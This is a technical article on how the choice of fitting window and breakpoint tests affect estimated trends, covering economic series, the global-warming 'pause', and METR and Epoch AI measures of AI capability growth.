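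Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, went back to Perron's series and estimated the break date in each instead of fixing it. Byrne and Perman (2006), in *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks*, compare the results for the 13 series in which Nelson and Plosser had found a unit root:

| Treatment of the break | Series that reject the unit root |
|---|---|
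| No break allowed | 0 of 13 |
| Date fixed from a known event (Perron) | 10 of 13 |
| Date estimated, large-sample thresholds (Zivot and Andrews) | 6 of 13 |
| Date estimated, simulated thresholds (Zivot and Andrews) | 3 of 13 |

The last two rows use the same data and search. Half of the findings that were significant under the large-sample correction were no longer significant when the thresholds came from simulations of series this short, and AI datasets are often even shorter.

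Zivot and Andrews, however, obtained stronger evidence than Perron against a unit root in industrial production and in nominal and real output. Banerjee and colleagues also found some evidence of the productivity slowdown when they treated the break date as unknown in postwar data for seven rich countries. They rejected a unit root in favour of a shifted trend only in Japan, but they concluded that average growth had fallen in the early 1970s in three of the seven. Economists who believed in a slowdown therefore had some evidence for it, but they were wrong to apply a p-value meant for a date picked in advance to a date picked with hindsight.

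### The supposed pause in global warming

Climate scientists had a similar argument about fitting windows. Global temperatures rose slowly for some years after 1998, an exceptionally hot El Niño year, and more than two hundred papers discussed a "pause" or "hiatus" in warming. In 2016 John Fyfe and colleagues wrote that warming from 2001 to 2014 had been significantly slower than from 1972 to 2000.

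In HadCRUT4, a British temperature record, the trend fell from 0.017 °C a year in the earlier period to 0.003 °C a year in the later one. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, calculate that if the underlying warming had stayed the same, a randomly chosen 14-year period would show a trend this low less than 2% of the time.

But the debate was about 2001–2014 because warming was slow in those years, and that period is only one of 30 overlapping 14-year windows from 1972 to 2014. Rahmstorf and colleagues therefore simulated 10,000 temperature histories with constant warming and the observed amount of noise. In 31% of them, at least one 14-year window warmed as slowly as 2001–2014. The share was 73% when they used NASA's record, which fills in more of the fast-warming Arctic.

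For the slightly different window of 2000–2012, the figure for NASA's record was 96%, so it would have been more surprising if no such slow period had turned up. Even these percentages are somewhat low, because the simulations held the window's length fixed, when people had also chosen that length after seeing the data.

Supporters of a pause in warming also made the mistake of fitting two separate lines and comparing only their slopes. Separate lines let temperature jump at the breakpoint, and comparing slopes alone doesn't account for that extra freedom. A Chow test does, and for a break in 2001 it gives a p-value of 6% in HadCRUT4 and 30% in the record from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. If the lines have to meet, as they probably should for a planet's temperature, the change in slope doesn't reach even 80% confidence in any of five records. None of these tests accounts for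 the choice of 2001 as the breakpoint.

Three record-hot years in a row then followed, from 2014 to 2016, and journalists began to ask whether warming had sped up. Rahmstorf and colleagues ran a change-point analysis, which estimates the number and dates of the bends together, on data through 2016 and found no change after 1980 in any of the five temperature records. They expected El Niño's contribution to 2016 to fade, but added that later temperatures might still reveal an acceleration from around 2014. Their result doesn't show that the rate of warming was perfectly constant, because noise could have hidden a small change, as Climate Change Post's *No slowdown, no acceleration* points out.

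### When the break is real

It would be a mistake to conclude that a single line is always the safe choice. The same change-point analysis that gave no pause and no surge gave three earlier bends in every record. In HadCRUT4 they fall around 1913, 1943 and 1975:

| Period | Warming per year |
|---|---|
| Before 1913 | −0.002 °C |
| 1913 to 1943 | 0.013 °C |
| 1943 to 1975 | −0.002 °C |
| 1975 to 2016 | 0.018 °C |

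Warming averaged about 0.010 °C a year from 1913 to 2016. Using that average to predict the next decade would give little more than half the recent rate.

Perron showed that if a series fluctuates around a trend with one break, the standard tests fail to reject a unit root however long the series is. The unmodelled break leaves the data far above or below the fitted line for years, which resembles the effect of shocks that never fade. The criticism of Perron's break dates didn't overturn this result.

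Guarding against false breaks also makes real ones harder to detect. Christiano worried that the search-adjusted thresholds might be too conservative for this reason. With a known date and the usual threshold, a slope change has to be about 2.8 times its standard error for the test to detect it 80% of the time. With a search-adjusted threshold of 8.68, it has to be up to 3.8 times its standard error, about a third larger. In a dataset of 15 or 20 frontier models, a modest acceleration could easily go undetected. A sup-F test that finds no significant break is therefore weak evidence of steady progress unless the analyst also calculates how large a change the test could have detected.

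A large F also doesn't establish that the trend changed suddenly, or on the best-fitting date, because slow changes raise F too. Byrne and Perman note that an economy may take several periods to adjust, and describe models with gradual shifts. A hinge fitted to a trend that steepens gradually will still produce a single best date, and the break may be highly significant even if nothing in particular happened then.

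An analyst can avoid the stricter threshold by fixing the breakpoint in advance, but Hansen insists that the reason for choosing it must be independent of the data. A date written down before the scores came in would qualify, but the launch of a new kind of model would not if the analyst picked it because scores rose faster afterwards.

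## Refitting the trend over every reasonable window

An analyst who can't justify one window over all others can fit the trend in each of them and report the whole set of results. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson described a general version of this in 2020 and called it specification curve analysis. For a growth rate, it works like this:

1. Before fitting anything, write down the earliest and latest defensible start dates, the same for end dates, and the steps between them. Set a minimum number of models per window.
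2. Fit the trend for every pair of start and end dates.
3. In the windows that matter most, drop each model in turn and refit.
4. Sort all the growth rates from lowest to highest and plot them. Below each one, mark the choices that produced it.

If the marks for one choice bunch together at one end of the plot, that choice drives the result.

When the data contain only frontier points, there are two ways to drop a model. Refitting the trend to the remaining points shows how much the fit depends on that model. Selecting the record-setters again before refitting shows what the trend would be if the model had never existed, because models that narrowly missed the record may then qualify. Without OpenAI's o3, for example, METR's original time-horizon data would have two new record-setters, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.

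### Why short windows give unstable slopes

Some spread between windows is inevitable, because a slope from a short window is much less precise. If the errors are independent and equally large at all dates, the standard error of a least-squares slope is

SE(b) = σ ÷ √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where σ is the typical distance of the points from the line. For n models spread evenly over T years, the sum under the root is about nT² ÷ 12, so

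SE(b) ≈ σ√12 ÷ (T√n)

Halving the window halves T, which doubles the standard error. If developers release models at a constant rate, it also halves n, which multiplies the standard error by another √2. Together, these changes multiply the standard error by 2√2, or about 2.8. The half-length window would need four times as many models as the full window to give an equally precise estimate.

A recent window will often show a rate well above or below the long-run rate even when the underlying trend has not changed. Each fit in a grid of windows needs a standard error or interval, because without one the most extreme estimates will seem the most interesting even if they are only noise.

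### METR's published doubling times

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The choice of window seemed to make little difference. With the very short tasks excluded, the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025. They also noted a possible acceleration in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but that estimate was based on six models.

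When METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it published doubling times for three windows and both versions of its task suite:

| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not run the new tasks on any model from before 2023, so the top right figure uses version 1.0 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR gave no intervals for the rates since 2024.

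These differences shift forecasts by more than a year. Kwa and colleagues asked when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes in version 1.1, about five doublings short of that. If each doubling takes 196 days, AI would reach the one-month horizon in July 2028. At 131 days the date is September 2027, and at 89 days it is February 2027.

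According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the group's members cut their assumed doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They cited the faster trend in version 1.1, newly measured models that stayed on the fast trend since 2024, and further analysis of the existing data. Partly as a result, one member's median date for AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the other's moved by a similar amount.

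People tend to leave out the fitting window when they repeat a rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) states that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, while four months is close to the version 1.1 rate since 2023.

### Separating the window from the tasks

The seven-month doubling time from 2025 and the 89-day doubling time from 2026 differ in both fitting window and version. METR's table lets us separate the two effects. On version 1.0, moving the start of the window from 2019 to 2024 makes the slope 1.8 times as steep. Keeping the 2024 start and switching to version 1.1 makes it another 1.23 times as steep. Together, the changes multiply the slope by 2.2, with the window accounting for about three-quarters of the increase on a log scale.

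The second step changed both the tasks and the set of models, because METR re-estimated fewer models. But it published both old and new estimates for seven models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. A least-squares line through these seven gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old estimates and 138 with the new ones. The new slope is 26% steeper, the same as the difference between METR's own rates since 2023, so the smaller set of models doesn't explain the faster trend.

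Most of the steepening comes from GPT-4. The new suite lowered the estimates for both of its versions, which are at the start of the window that opens in 2023. Among the five models from 2025, the new estimates make the slope only 3% steeper. In the window since 2019, GPT-4 is near the middle, so lowering its estimates makes the series less straight without changing the slope of the fitted line. For that window, METR found the same doubling time as before and a slightly worse fit to a straight line.

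METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had little effect on the estimates. When it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, the estimates differed by one to three minutes.

The version 1.1 rate since 2023 falls inside the version 1.0 interval. As METR points out, this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how the rate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of their tasks.

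### A check by hand

The version 1.0 estimates, which Epoch AI reproduces with release dates, are enough for a rough calculation. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.36 minutes in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 288.9 minutes on November 24, 2025. The ratio is 53.9, or 5.75 doublings, over 986 days. That is 171 days per doubling. The same calculation for other pairs gives these two-point slopes, all on version 1.0 data:

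| Start | End: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 19, 2025; 161.75 minutes) | End: Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025; 288.9 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023; 5.36 minutes) | 200 days | 171 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024; 18.68 minutes) | 166 days | 132 days |

Ending the fitting window five days earlier lowers the estimated growth rate by 14% for the long window and 20% for the short one, though AI progress itself presumably didn't change in those five days. The intervals for the two final models, 75 to 348 minutes and 109 to 1,225 minutes, overlap heavily.

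Two-point slopes exaggerate this sensitivity because they ignore every model in between. But if two reasonable choices of endpoint give very different slopes, the full fit needs checking too.

### The full grid

The grid should include every model that set a record. Epoch AI's table dates three models by a later version, so the fits below use the original releases: GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4o in May 2024. This gives 17 frontier points. Start dates after 2019 are six months apart, and each window must contain at least five models. Each cell shows the doubling time in days from a least-squares fit.

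| First models included | To June 2025 | To September 2025 | To November 19, 2025 | To November 24, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 208 | 201 | 200 | 196 |
| January 2023 | 191 | 174 | 174 | 166 |
| July 2023 | 149 | 146 | 151 | 145 |
| January 2024 | 117 | 129 | 137 | 132 |
| July 2024 | 112 | 133 | 145 | 136 |
| January 2025 | – | 158 | 187 | 150 |

Two cells in the last column match METR's published version 1.0 rates almost exactly. The fit since 2019 gives 196 days, the same as METR's, and the fit since 2023 gives 166 days, against METR's 165. The fit since January 2024 gives 132 days, but METR published 109. METR's 109-day figure must reflect some choice other than the window, and METR gave no interval for it, so it deserves less weight than the other two.

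The start date affects the estimated doubling time much more than the end date does. In the last column, moving the start from 2019 to January 2024 shortens the doubling time by 64 days. Moving the end from June to November 2025 changes the doubling time in the first row by only 12 days.

The grid also shows why the choice of fitting window seemed unimportant in early 2025. With data to June 2025, the rates since 2019 and since 2023 differ by only 9%. Fits starting in 2024 already gave a much faster rate, but they used only five to seven models.

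Leaving out one model at a time shows which models most affect the estimate. In the window from January 2023 to November 24, 2025, the doubling time is 166 days with all 14 models. It falls to 145 days without the original GPT-4 and rises to 173 without GPT-4o or 174 without Claude Opus 4.5. Dropping any of the other eleven changes it by less than two days. In the window that starts in January 2025, which has seven models, the doubling time ranges from 128 to 187 days depending on which model is dropped.

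The slope since January 2023 is 2.2 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.16, which gives a 95% interval of 143 to 198 days for the doubling time. The slope since January 2025 is 2.4 doublings a year, but its standard error is 0.43 and the interval for the doubling time is 103 to 276 days. This wider interval is compatible with both the 109-day doubling time since 2024 in METR's version 1.0 and a slowdown to below the rate since 2019.

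### Errors that no choice of window removes

All these fits treat the time horizons as known, so errors in the horizons carry over into every cell. METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions gives a sense of their size:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in both directions |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
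| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting a mistake in the fitting code | Up to 20% lower for recent models |

The mistake was a penalty term that made every success curve too shallow. It raised the estimates for strong models and tended to lower them for weak ones, which made the trend too steep. METR corrected it on March 3, 2026, five weeks after publishing the version 1.1 rates, so the 131 and 89 days in the table above are probably a little too short.

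METR also measured how noisy the task lengths are. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. This random noise partly averages out across the task suite.

An error changes the estimated growth rate only if it affects early and late models differently. Doubling every horizon, for example, would move the whole line up without changing its slope. But if only the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 were 35% lower, the doubling time would rise from 196 to 198 days in the fit starting in 2019, from 166 to 172 days in the fit starting in January 2023, and from 150 to 183 days in the fit starting in January 2025.

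*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's whole calculation and reached a similar conclusion. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not rule out that METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would bias the slope of the trend.

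Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a related worry that a consistent error in METR's guesses at the lengths of the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The long-run rate would be less affected. If such an error had doubled the measured horizons of the latest models, it would account for one of the nearly 13 doublings since GPT-2, but one of only 2.4 between February and November 2025.

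The same proportional increase in time horizon may also take more ability at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models while letting the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. It found that 2-minute tasks are barely easier for AI than 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In that flatter range, a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in horizon, which may be why GPT-4's estimates moved so much when METR changed the tasks.

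Frontier models were in this flat range from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, so a fitting window that starts in those years includes some easy doublings. These don't explain the faster growth since then. On version 1.0 data, the two-point slope is 239 days per doubling across the flat range and 121 days per doubling from there to Claude Opus 4.5. Giving the easy doublings less weight would make the earlier growth even slower and widen the gap.

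### How to read the curve

The grid's 23 doubling times, sorted into a specification curve, range from 112 to 208 days, with a median of 150. All eight windows that start in 2019 or January 2023 give doubling times of at least 166 days. Of the 15 that start later, all but one give 158 days or less. The exception starts in January 2025 and ends just before Claude Opus 4.5.

Every window gives a doubling time of less than seven months, so time horizons grew at least 3.3x a year. Every window that starts in July 2023 or later also gives a faster rate than every window that starts in 2019. The conclusion that recent growth has outpaced the long-run average therefore doesn't depend on Claude Opus 4.5 or on the new tasks.

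Claims about the exact current growth rate are less robust. On version 1.0 data, only two of the 23 windows give a doubling time of four months or less, and both open in 2024 and close in June 2025. No window gives three months, and METR's 89-day estimate depends on both a 2024 start and the revised tasks. The results also don't support a further acceleration within 2025. The windows that open in January 2025 show slower growth than all those that open in 2024, but their intervals are too wide to establish a slowdown.

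Two windows out of 23 does not mean a 9% probability. The fits share most of their data, with Claude Opus 4.5 alone appearing in six of them, and an analyst could change the fraction by adding more start dates in 2019 or 2024. The curve shows which choices a conclusion depends on, but analysts still have to justify each choice separately. For instance, someone forecasting the next year has good reason to prefer a recent window if they think reasoning models changed how progress works. A formal test is needed to determine whether the series really bends, as Epoch AI concluded when it dated a 40% acceleration to October 2024.

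Comparisons with other benchmarks should use the same window. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a different set of coding tasks, with human times estimated by language models. It gives a doubling time of about five months for June 2023 to February 2026 and describes this as fairly consistent with METR's seven months. The agreement is closer when the windows start at about the same time, since METR's version 1.0 data give a doubling time of 145 to 151 days, just under five months, in the windows that open in July 2023.

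METR has since changed its tasks again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report results from an updated evaluation in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. An analyst would again need to fit the same models over the same window on both sets of tasks before comparing a growth rate from this suite with the 131 or 196 days above.

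## Testing a breakpoint against a single trend

Fitting a trend over a grid of windows shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on the start and end dates, but it doesn't test whether the trend has a breakpoint. The best-documented test for a breakpoint in AI capabilities is Epoch AI's, which found that ECI growth nearly doubled in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The scores are public, so anyone can recompute the test statistic, correct for the search over breakpoint dates, and try other trend models on the same data.

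### The test behind the April 2024 break

Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Its public index leaves out models from before 2023, so it relaxed the entry rules to get a longer series. Its 5,000 candidate breakpoints lay between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the 17 frontier points' dates, and at each one it chose both slopes of the hinge together. (An earlier version fitted the second line separately and then shifted it to meet the first. Correcting this moved the breakpoint by one day.)

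The published analysis gives no F statistic, but the AIC scores, 48.8 for the single line and 43.6 for the hinge, contain enough information to recover it. The hinge has two more parameters than the line, which cost it 4 points of AIC, and it still wins by 5.2. The term n·ln(RSS ÷ n) must therefore have fallen by 9.2. With n = 17,

RSS of the line ÷ RSS of the hinge = e^(9.2 ÷ 17) ≈ 1.72

F = (1.72 − 1) × 14 ≈ 10

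The 14 is the number of points minus three, because a hinge with a fixed date has three coefficients. Refitting both models to the published scores gives squared errors of 237 for the line and 138 for the hinge, which confirms the result.

If an analyst had chosen April 8, 2024 as the breakpoint before looking at the data, an F-statistic of 10 with 1 and 14 degrees of freedom would give a p-value of about 0.007. That p-value is too small if the analyst chose the date by searching the data for a breakpoint.

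### Allowing for the search

How much too small the p-value is depends on the errors. In the simplest case, they are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance at every date. A formula that the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1939 then gives an upper limit on the p-value, based on how much the shape of the hinge changes as its date moves across the search range. For these 17 dates, the limit is about 4%, roughly six times the p-value that ignores the search. The break is therefore only just significant at the 5% level, for which an F of roughly 9.4 would be enough.

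The real errors don't fit that description. The five earliest models account for nearly four-fifths of the hinge's squared error, so the noise is much larger at the start of the series. The points are also record-setters, whose errors tend to be related. A better p-value has to come from a simulation that copies these features:

1. Keep the real release dates of all 149 models, and draw a straight line for the best ability available at each date.
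2. Place each model below the line by a gap drawn from the gaps in the real data.
3. Add a random error to each score, as large as that model's published interval implies. Let models that share benchmarks have related errors.
4. Keep the models that set a record. Adjust the line in step 1 until these simulated records rise by 10.9 points a year on average, which is the slope of the single line through the real ones.
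5. Run the full search over 5,000 dates, and write down the largest F and the slope ratio at that date.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of runs in which the largest F is 10 or more.

The same runs also show how often a steady trend produces a slope ratio of 1.85 or more. Laboratories improve in jumps, so simulating only measurement error would make the series too smooth and the p-value too small. The hardest choice is how uneven to make the simulated progress, so it is best to report the p-value for several levels of unevenness.

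*Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2015) gives a quicker method. The analyst fits the single line, multiplies each residual by a random number from a standard normal distribution, and searches the resulting series for a hinge. Repeating this thousands of times gives the distribution of the largest F when there is no bend. Because each residual stays at its own date, the errors stay larger for early models. But the method draws the errors independently and doesn't rebuild the frontier. Its theory also assumes variables without a trend, which rules out calendar dates.

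Hansen used 218 years of American data to test the claim that economic growth slows once government debt passes some level. The best-fitting hinge was at a debt of about 44% of GDP. If Hansen had fixed the debt level beforehand, the test statistic of 5.66 would have had a p-value of about 2%, but the simulation, which accounts for choosing the level that fit best, gave 15%.

The AI benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes with a test of this kind. The benchmark measures how well models design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate, fixed AI system writes and runs the code. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time human experts need to reach a score divided by the computing time a model needs, so a model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the score in half the time.

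Jaffe and Sherburn fitted separate lines before and after each model's release date, leaving at least three models on each side, and kept the date with the largest F-statistic. They then ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series that had no break, which they made by resampling the residuals from the single-line fit.

| Measure | Largest F | p-value after the search | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
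| Compute multiplier | 26.5 | Below 0.001 | 14.0 months before December 2025, 3.0 after |
| Final score relative to the best expert | 7.2 | 0.12 | 14.6 months throughout |

Both measures come from the same model runs and peak at the same date, December 11, 2025, but only the first shows a significant break. The models became much faster at matching the experts without a comparable change in how good their final results were. Resampling residuals one at a time breaks up any streaks of high or low errors, so the p-values are probably somewhat too small. Correcting for this is unlikely to change the significance of an F of 26.5, but even a small correction could make Epoch AI's F of 10 non-significant.

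### Whether AIC and BIC charge enough

Epoch AI converts its AIC scores into an evidence ratio of 13.5 and its BIC scores into a Bayes factor of 5.7, both in favour of the hinge. Both scores penalize the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, so these figures are reliable only if that penalty is appropriate.

The hinge has the lower AIC whenever it reduces n·ln(RSS ÷ n) by more than 4. If the errors are independent and equally large, Hotelling's formula implies that this happens in at most a third of steady series with these 17 dates. For BIC, where the threshold is 5.7, the limit is about a sixth. Counting the break date as one extra parameter therefore penalizes the search too little, and a lower AIC alone is weak evidence of a break. The observed reduction of 9.2 is well above both thresholds, which is why the p-value is nearer 4%.

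AIC also penalizes complex models too little when there are few data points. The usual small-sample correction adds 2k(k + 1) ÷ (n − k − 1) to each score, which reduces the hinge's lead from 5.2 to 2.7.

Epoch AI also reports that the hinge beat the line on AIC in 90% of 2,000 bootstrap samples, and on BIC in about 80%. It takes this as a sign that the break is fairly robust. But Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014) explain in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* that the bootstrap favours complex models. Even if the true trend is straight, the original data will bend a little by chance. Resampling carries that bend into every bootstrap sample and adds new noise.

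For a simple test of an average, Janitza and colleagues show that bootstrapping doubles the variance of the test statistic. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has a rate of 17% on bootstrap samples. AIC accepts one unnecessary parameter in about 16% of original datasets but in about 32% of bootstrap samples. They cite a corrected version of AIC with a penalty of 3 per parameter instead of 2. The hinge would then have to overcome a penalty of 6 in each bootstrap sample, not 4, and would probably have the lower corrected AIC in fewer than 90% of the samples.

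Another remedy is to draw smaller samples without replacement, so that no model appears twice. A bootstrap sample of 17 points contains only about 11 different models on average, and a bend fits repeated points more easily.

The same caution applies to a robustness check by Jaffe and Sherburn. They report that at least 91% of bootstrap samples show a significant break in every variation but one. When they drop the two newest models, the share is 82%. Their test against series without a break is much better evidence.

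### An acceleration or a pause

A significant F means that a hinge fits better than a straight line. It doesn't mean that a hinge is the right shape. The slopes between a few of the 17 frontier points suggest a different one:

| From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021), 104.0 | GPT-4 (March 2023), 125.8 | 17 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), 125.8 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), 127.3 | 1.4 |
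| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), 127.3 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), 154.0 | 16.6 |

Progress was about as fast before GPT-4 as after April 2024, with a nearly flat year in between. On this reading, progress resumed its old rate in April 2024. A hinge can't represent a pause, so its slope before April 2024 averages the fast early growth with the flat year, giving 8.3 points a year.

The pause can be tested the same way as the acceleration. The last model in the next table has one slope for the periods before March 2023 and after April 2024, and another slope between those dates. Both dates count as parameters because they were chosen by looking at the scores.

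| Trend model | Parameters | Squared error | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Smooth curve (quadratic) | 3 | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Hinge in April 2024 | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Steady slope with a pause | 5 | 93 | 38.9 | 43.1 |

The pause model improves on the hinge by about as much as the hinge improves on the line. Its slope is 15.9 points a year before and after the pause and 0.6 during it, so it includes no lasting acceleration. Fitting the smooth curve is a rough version of the comparison with smooth exponential growth that Epoch AI left for future work.

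This result depends on the three earliest models, so it isn't conclusive evidence of a pause. Their scores are very uncertain: 82 to 110 for Gopher, 89 to 116 for GLaM and 94 to 127 for Megatron-Turing NLG. Varying only Gopher's score across its interval gives first slopes from 13 to 34 points a year, compared with the original estimate of 17.

If the series starts at GPT-3.5 (March 2022) instead, the rate up to GPT-4 is only about 7 points a year. The hinge then fits much better than the pause model, with a squared error of 33 compared with 67. But GPT-3.5's interval, 104 to 122, is consistent with rates from 4 to 22 points a year.

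Epoch AI's reply is that leaving out models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. Refitting the hinge to the December 2025 scores from different starting points supports this for the existence of a bend, though not for its size:

| First model | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 4.2 | 15.9 | 3.8 | 62 |
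| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.3 | 16.0 | 12 | 41 |

In the last row, every breakpoint between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) fits equally well, because GPT-4 is the only model before the breakpoint. The table uses the latest of these dates. The ratio of 12 compares the recent rate with a single flat year, so it doesn't mean that AI progress became twelve times faster.

The slope after the bend hardly changes, so a rate of about 16 points a year since spring 2024 is well supported. The claim that progress "nearly doubled" is much weaker, since two of the three ratios lie outside the published interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The two readings give the same recent rate but different risks for a forecaster, because if 2023 was a pause, another flat year could follow.

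### How precisely the data date the change

An interval for the breakpoint must also account for the search for its date. Jaffe and Sherburn searched for the breakpoint again in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples. It fell on December 11, 2025 in 48% of the samples and on the release date of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. The 95% interval for the doubling time after the breakpoint was 1.7 to 5.0 months. Holding the date fixed would have narrowed it to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

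Another method is to test each candidate date and keep those that the test doesn't reject. *Robust Inference for Threshold Regression Models* (Hidalgo and Lee, 2017) recommends a bootstrap version of this when nobody knows whether the trend bends or jumps. It shows that if the fitted model allows a jump but the trend actually bends, the estimated date converges at a cube-root rate. Halving its error then takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

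A simple way to estimate an interval for the ECI's breakpoint date is to compare the hinge's squared error at each possible date with the minimum across dates, using ordinary F thresholds. This gives a 90% interval from about September 2023 to November 2024, which includes OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models on September 12, 2024. Epoch AI's bootstrap interval ends shortly before that release, on August 19.

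With the hinge fixed at September 12, 2024, the slope ratio is again 1.85 and F is 6.9, which gives a p-value of 0.02 if an analyst had chosen that date in advance. The ECI data are therefore compatible with a bend that began with reasoning models, even though the best-fitting date is five months earlier.

### Break tests on time horizons

METR's time horizons are a second series to test, though many of the same models appear in it. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, while independent analysts who searched METR's data for a breakpoint placed it between February and April.

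Release dates can explain much of the disagreement. Using the dates in Epoch AI's table, a search over the frontier points gives a bend in early October 2024 and a slope ratio of 1.4, in line with the published result. But the three models that the table dates by later versions include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the late dates keep both off the frontier. Using the original releases gives a different answer:

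| Dates used | Frontier points | Best breakpoint | Doubling time before and after | Slope ratio | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 15 | October 2024 | 200 and 140 days | 1.4 | 10 |
| Original releases | 17 | May 2024 | 225 and 135 days | 1.7 | 20 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are well below the single trend line, so adding them back to the data makes the estimated growth before the breakpoint slower and the bend sharper. An F-statistic of 20 is strong evidence against a single line, even after searching for the best breakpoint, unless the errors are heavily autocorrelated. However, the estimated breakpoint date moves by five months when three release dates change.

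One of the independent analysts repeated the breakpoint search several thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the points. Half of the resulting breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% fell at the start of 2023 or before. This spread understates the uncertainty, because any two samples share most of their points. For a well-behaved estimate, it would need to be about twice as wide to reflect the actual uncertainty.

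The estimated date of a breakpoint can also depend on how ability is converted to human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly match METR's published time horizons on a log scale (R² = 0.996), so a bend in METR's series is also a bend in estimated ability. The match does not hold for the horizons Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so their horizons rise quickly as models cross that range. Frontier models crossed it between 2023 and late 2024, so a breakpoint search on those horizons could give a different date.

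Shapes other than a hinge also fit the data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models the time horizons with one S-curve for base models and another for reasoning. In this model, growth from base models starts to slow just after the release of o1-preview in September 2024, and most of the later gains come from reasoning. The model fits METR's data more closely than a single exponential does, but the paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't rigorous, because the S-curves have more parameters. The two models' forecasts differ greatly, since the S-curves level off unless there is another breakthrough.

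### How soon a real acceleration would show

A test can also miss a real change. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the method behind the ECI, simulated how long it would take to detect one. They generated models whose ability rose steadily and then faster, gave them scores on artificial benchmarks, and estimated their abilities from those scores alone. A typical setup had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a quarter of the benchmarks. They then searched for the best hinge through the frontier points and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio passed a set threshold.

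With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference. (As printed, the formula adds noise only to models from before the acceleration. If the code did the same, detection would look faster than it really is.)

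The method's speed comes with many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught all of them, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. The researchers recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation, and suggest that better statistical methods could reduce the false alarms.

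On the real data, the method put a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. This analysis uses the same method and largely the same benchmark scores as the ECI result, so it is not independent confirmation.

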